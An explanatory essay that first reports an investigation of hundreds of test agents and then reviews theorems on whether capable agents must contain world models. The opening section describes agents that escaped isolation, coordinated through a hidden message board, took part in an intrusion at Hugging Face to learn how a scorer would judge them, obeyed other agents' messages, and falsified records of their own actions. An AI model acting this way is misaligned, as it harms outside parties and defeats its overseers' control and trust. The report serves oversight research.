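In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, after exchanging written plans for several days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

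Each agent was given a security exercise that involved using a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of these exercises were unintentionally impossible to solve that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. Around 700 went on to take part in the intrusion.

The evidence of coordination is strong because investigators could often trace a message to the agent that wrote it and the agents that read it. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments posted on the message board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with this agent, either directly or through others. The agents also developed shared terms such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other's work, though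 they sometimes still conflicted.

Agents wrote their plans down, so the plans could outlast them. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same exercise and much more budget left, and the newcomer became the coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own exercise to get information for the others. Agents recruiting for this role looked for others with little budget left, so they were taking account of one another's circumstances. But they could often read about those circumstances in messages, and didn't have to infer them from behaviour as the kitchen agents did.

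METR concludes that the agents took part in the intrusion mainly to find out how an automated scorer would judge their work, rather than to steal answers. They had already found a way to produce the hidden data without using the intended weakness, but after reading a paper about the exercises, they expected the scorer to examine their transcripts and reject such a solution. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they had.

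The agents put a great deal of effort into getting past a check that didn't exist. This mistake is some of the best evidence about their motives, because it is easier to explain if their expectations about the scorer guided them than if they wrote about the scorer only to justify what they would have done anyway.

It is less clear why individual agents joined the intrusion. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90 per cent took part. According to METR, they recognised that the intrusion was unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. One researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations. They may therefore have treated messages from other agents as instructions, and a learned habit of complying could lead them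 to act the same way and write much the same reasons for it.

The reasons a model writes down can have little effect on what it does. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied test scenarios in which models resort to blackmail. They measured the effect of part of a model's reasoning by having the model rewrite the rest many times. Sentences about self-preservation had only a small effect on the outcome, although a reader might well take them for the motive.

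The METR transcripts cover a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board, and in about 7 per cent of them agents had falsified some records of their own actions. METR found only small-scale falsification, but more skilful cases would be harder to detect. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. That model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the intrusion ran on it.

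The coordinator seemed to lose interest in the intrusion when other agents found no connection between Hugging Face and the exercises, as one would expect if it was looking for a way to pass. But its transcript ends soon afterwards. Many other agents had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, apparently because something shut them down, so the drop in activity that followed is weak evidence of what the agents wanted.

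A more direct test would restart agents from just before they joined and change the messages they read. Telling some agents that Hugging Face held no information about the scorer should make fewer of them join if they wanted that information, and should have less effect if they join out of a habit of helping. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour in similar situations. METR also suggests experiments that remove parts of the training data to find out where the behaviour came from, which its own investigation didn't cover. About 95 per cent of the agents in the intrusion ran on an internal research model that METR couldn't query, and OpenAI says it has since deactivated that model and closed it to research.

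## When an agent must contain a model of its world

Researchers had to read and alter the internal activity of Sokoban networks, chess networks and language models to find out whether these systems look ahead. A mathematical proof could replace some of that work by showing that no agent can do well at a certain kind of task without a model of its world. Success at the task would then be enough to show that an agent has such a model. Several theorists have claimed results of this kind, but they mean different things by "model".

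### Every good regulator

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that anything that regulates a system as well and as simply as possible must be a model of that system. Their examples of regulators include an airport's control tower. They thought the theorem also applied to the brain, which would have to learn by forming models of its environment.

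In Conant and Ashby's set-up, an event occurs in the system, the regulator responds, and the event and response together determine the outcome. The best regulator makes outcomes vary least. Conant and Ashby measure this variation by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more numerous and more evenly spread. As *good regulator theorem* (2021) notes, the set-up is essentially a single-step decision problem.

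Their proof can be followed with a building's climate controller that can heat, cool or do nothing on cold, mild or hot days:

1. Suppose an optimal controller sometimes heats and sometimes does nothing on cold days, and that this leads to two different room temperatures.
2. It could choose the response that leads to the commoner temperature more often, which would lower the entropy. (With only two outcomes, a 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits and a 70–30 split has 0.88.)
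3. The controller was therefore not optimal after all. On each kind of day, all the responses an optimal controller uses must lead to the same temperature.
4. It can keep one response for each kind of day and drop the others without any loss.

The simplest optimal regulator follows a fixed rule, such as heating on cold days and cooling on hot ones. Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model because its rule maps events in the system to the regulator's responses. They acknowledge that other regulators can do equally well without being models, but call these unnecessarily complex.

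Critics consider this definition of a model too weak. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the rule may assign the same response to every condition. If full cooling brings a room to 15°C in any weather, a controller that always cools fully produces an outcome with zero entropy. It therefore counts as a model of the weather, although it never responds to the weather and 15°C need not be the desired temperature. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth calls the 1970 paper's title and summary misleading, because modelling a system usually means reconstructing the values of its variables. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the definition includes even systems that use no internal model, so the theorem is not evidence that agents need one.

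The theorem also applies to both feedback control and prediction, so it doesn't separate them. Conant and Ashby considered feedback control primitive because it needs an error before it can act. A cow's brain can respond to a fall in blood temperature, but only after the blood has cooled. Nerves in the cow's skin can also sense icy air, the cause of the cooling, so its body produces heat before its blood cools. By the theorem's standard, a fielder who only cancels the ball's optical acceleration could count as a model of the ball.

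Wentworth tried to repair the theorem. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes one of his versions, in which the regulator has imperfect knowledge of the system and maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy. In another version, Wentworth says, an information bottleneck can force a regulator to build a real internal model. For example, a scout who must write a short report before learning what the mission will be has to describe the terrain, because the best move depends on the mission.

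### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, but it changes what it means to have a model. In this version, an agent is a good regulator if, from suitable starting conditions, it and its environment stay within an acceptable range of states forever.

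For example, suppose a thermostat controls the heater in a room that warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. After each step, the thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater off at 21°C or on at 19°C. Otherwise it leaves the heater as it is. If the room starts at 19°C with the heater on, the temperature goes to 20, 21, 20 and 19°C, and the cycle repeats. At the start of a step, the heater is therefore always on at 19°C, always off at 21°C, and either on or off at 20°C.

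An observer can therefore describe the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19 or 20°C whenever the heater is on, and at 20 or 21°C whenever it is off. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew that the room was at 19 or 20°C and heated it for one step would expect 20 or 21°C, and a reading of 21°C would then rule out 20°C. After that reading, the thermostat switches to "off". The belief that goes with "off" is less precise than the reading, which Virgo and colleagues allow, but it still includes the true temperature.

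An agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs that update consistently and imply that its goal is always met. This has been proved for deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

Virgo and colleagues emphasise that the observer chooses the interpretation, although the patterns of behaviour that make it possible are real. The model may also be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its supposed belief that the door is in an acceptable position never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Unlike Conant and Ashby, Virgo and colleagues do not conclude from their theorem that designers of regulators must make models.

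An observer can attribute beliefs to any successful regulator, even the thermostat, which contains only a switch and two thresholds. Being able to attribute beliefs to an agent therefore doesn't help distinguish a feedback controller from a planner. Finding a model inside the agent is different, as when researchers found part of one in the Sokoban network.

### An agent that can pursue many goals

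Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a more demanding claim, that an observer can recover a world model from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent. They define a world model as an estimate, with limited error, of how likely each action in each state is to lead to each possible next state.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent receives a goal along with the history so far, and always makes the same choice given the same goal and history.

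The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of these sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. Some goals offer alternatives, as in the paper's example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

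The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has to satisfy a **regret bound**, which limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent:

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

This must hold for every goal up to depth n. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent reaches a goal half the time, this agent must reach it at least 40 per cent of the time.

### How a choice between two goals reveals a probability

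Suppose that pulling a lever turns a lamp green with a probability the experimenter doesn't know, and red otherwise. The experimenter gives a robot a goal that it can reach in either of two ways:

- press the left button, then pull the lever ten times and get green at most k times
- press the right button, then pull the lever ten times and get green more than k times.

The robot has no influence over the lamp, so its choice of button is a bet. If the chance of green is 70 per cent, the probabilities are as follows:

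| k | At most k greens | More than k greens | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The experimenter raises k one step at a time and looks only at which button the robot presses first. An optimal robot switches to the left button at k = 7. Richens and colleagues estimate the probability by subtracting a half from this k and dividing by the number of pulls, which gives 6.5/10 = 0.65. The goal has a depth of 21, because each of the 10 pulls adds two sub-goals (pulling the lever and getting the required colour) and the first button press adds one.

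A less capable robot may switch at the wrong point. When δ is 0.5, it can bet on the less likely alternative if that is at least half as likely as the other. It could then switch at 6, 7 or 8, but not at 5 or 9.

The proof turns this into a general limit. If p is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] )

When p is 0.7 and δ is 0.2, the limit on the error is 0.104 at depth 50 and 0.051 at depth 200. The limit shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the depth, so quadrupling the depth roughly halves it. Richens and colleagues show that it shrinks faster for agents that are close to optimal.

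Depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must still encode the probability to within 0.104 if it maintains that rate to a depth of about 390. However, an agent could still treat a rare event as impossible. At depth 50 with δ at 0.2, the error limit for an event with a probability of 0.01 is about 0.02, which is larger than the probability itself.

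### Short and long horizons

Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent needs to be optimal only for goals it must reach at the next step, its choices put no limits on the probabilities.

Suppose the robot's goal is to see green immediately, and both buttons turn the lamp green equally often. Either button is then optimal, whether the chance of green is 10 or 90 per cent, so we can't infer the chance from the robot's choices. An agent that looks only one step ahead may still contain a world model, but its success doesn't prove that it does.

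The theorem for deeper goals is also weak when the depth is small. For an event with an even chance, the limit on the error rules nothing out until the depth exceeds three, even for a perfect agent. An agent must contain a world model only when it can handle many goals that have many parts.

Richens and colleagues call these long-horizon goals, but depth is the number of sub-goals, not the number of steps. An agent may take a thousand steps to reach one sub-goal that it only has to reach "eventually". A long game such as Pong doesn't require the player to pursue different sequences of sub-goals. Richens and colleagues don't discuss such games, but it follows from their definitions that success in one isn't enough to meet the theorem's conditions.

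### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount. They then asked the agents to bet on whether an event would happen several times in a row or fail to happen several times in a row. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities:

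| Maximum depth of the goals | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The estimates were fairly accurate even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so broke the regret bound. But the error didn't halve between depths of 50 and 200. Asking the same agent about deeper goals can't reveal more than it has learned. After 10,000 random steps, an agent has tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times on average. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03, so most of the remaining error is probably in what the agent learned. The researchers found the predicted improvement when they compared agents by the depth at which their average regret stayed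 below 0.04.

The agents in this experiment were model-based, so each learned a model and used it to choose its bets. The recovery method used only the bets. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model that an agent is known to have, but it doesn't test whether model-free training produces one.

### Hidden states and simpler bets

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, relaxed several of the assumptions. One extension allows agents to choose at random but requires δ to be below 0.5, because an agent that tosses a coin for every bet always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing about its world.

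Another extension reduces the number of goals an agent has to be good at. With ten pulls of the lever, the original pair of goals covers all 1,024 possible orders of red and green. Cifuentes needs only two sequences at a time, such as "green every time for r pulls" and "red every time for s pulls". When the chance of green is 70 per cent, three greens in a row (34 per cent) are more likely than a single red (30 per cent), but four greens in a row (24 per cent) are less likely. An optimal robot would therefore choose three greens over one red, and one red over four greens. Those two choices place the chance of green between about 68 and 72 per cent. Cifuentes proves that with such pairs the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than one over the square root of n.

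Surprisingly, the result also holds for agents that can't fully observe their environment, even if every state looks the same to them. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no deadline, so after its first action the agent can move at random and still do as well as possible. It only has to know which of two events is more likely. The goals also refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without realising it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the true probabilities. Cifuentes also suspects that a penalty for taking too long could make the result false.

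This explanation also helps make sense of the original theorem, since an agent that reliably wins bets about how often something happens must have information about how often it happens. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of tasks would support the same conclusion, but they leave identifying them to future work.

### What follows for particular agents

The theorem applies to general agents, which Richens and colleagues define partly by their ability to pursue a wide range of goals. It therefore doesn't cover the simulated hunters or the pricing programs, which each learned to do one thing, though Richens and colleagues don't discuss these cases. Nobody can give a trained hunter a different goal and watch how its choices change.

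Richens and colleagues also say that the theorem proves that an agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. In the lever example, a robot could follow a ten-entry table that lists the right button for k from 0 to 6 and the left button for k from 7 to 9. An experimenter would recover the same estimate from this robot as from one that calculated its bets. The table is a cached policy, but it also counts as a small world model because it contains information about the lamp.

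A table of answers for every goal would be impossibly large, since the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A real general agent would therefore need some way to compress or compute its answers. That makes planning more plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove that the agent plans, and a network might generalise from stored answers without planning.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is right if it means that a general agent must acquire information about how its world works. It doesn't require designers to build a separate model into the agent, because the result holds however the agent was trained. The researchers still see the result as a reason to favour agents with explicit models.

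Other agents appear in the theorem only as part of the environment. Richens and colleagues mention social cognition as one possible use of a world model, but the tasks in their proof involve a single agent. Any conclusion about rivals is therefore an inference from the theorem's assumptions. A rival with fixed behaviour is like the lamp, because the agent needs to know how likely each of the rival's moves is but not why the rival makes them. If the rival learns, the probabilities change and the theorem no longer applies.

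The theorem doesn't show that an agent tracks a rival's beliefs either. If those beliefs affect what the rival does, they have to be part of the state, and in the original version the agent can see the whole state. Cifuentes's version allows hidden states, which could include beliefs. But to show that the agent models how those beliefs change, it would have to assume that the agent is already good at goals that refer to them, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

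### From behaviour to architecture

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, has asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. One architecture he suggests has a world model, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal. He doesn't think the question is well specified, and he mostly doubts that anyone can define its terms in a way that makes the answer yes and is still useful. Defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce, for example, would make the implication trivially true.

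One objection is that a giant lookup table listing the right action for every situation could behave just like an agent without modelling or searching for anything. Garrabrant replies that the table may not be a counterexample, because producing it might require a search by an agent-like architecture. A short program could print every possible table, but picking out the right one might then require such an architecture. The longer version of his conjecture is therefore that an agent-like architecture must exist in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought it to the observer's attention.

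Animals with fixed routines make the conjecture harder to state. A *Sphex* wasp responds to a given stimulus the same way every time, and natural selection shaped that response. Garrabrant would like his definition to count evolution as the agent-like process in the wasp's history. But he suspects that evolution alone may not produce behaviour much more agent-like than the wasp's unless it first produces something that does its own searching.

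A stricter question is whether the world model and the search must be separate parts inside the system. The good regulator theorem can't settle this, because it concerns only how responses relate to events. The answer isn't obvious, since a program could repeatedly build a rough model of the world, adjust its plan slightly to suit that model, and then discard the model. It might arrive at a good plan without ever storing an overall picture of the world.

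Garrabrant's reply to the lookup-table objection works well for the guard robot that trained overnight against a simulated rival, because its training used a model. The guard trained by Q-learning is a harder case because it learned without one. The conjecture covers this guard only if trial and error counts as search and experience of the real hall can replace a model. With definitions that broad, strategic behaviour could be evidence of how an agent came to exist, but it would reveal little about how the agent chooses its next move.
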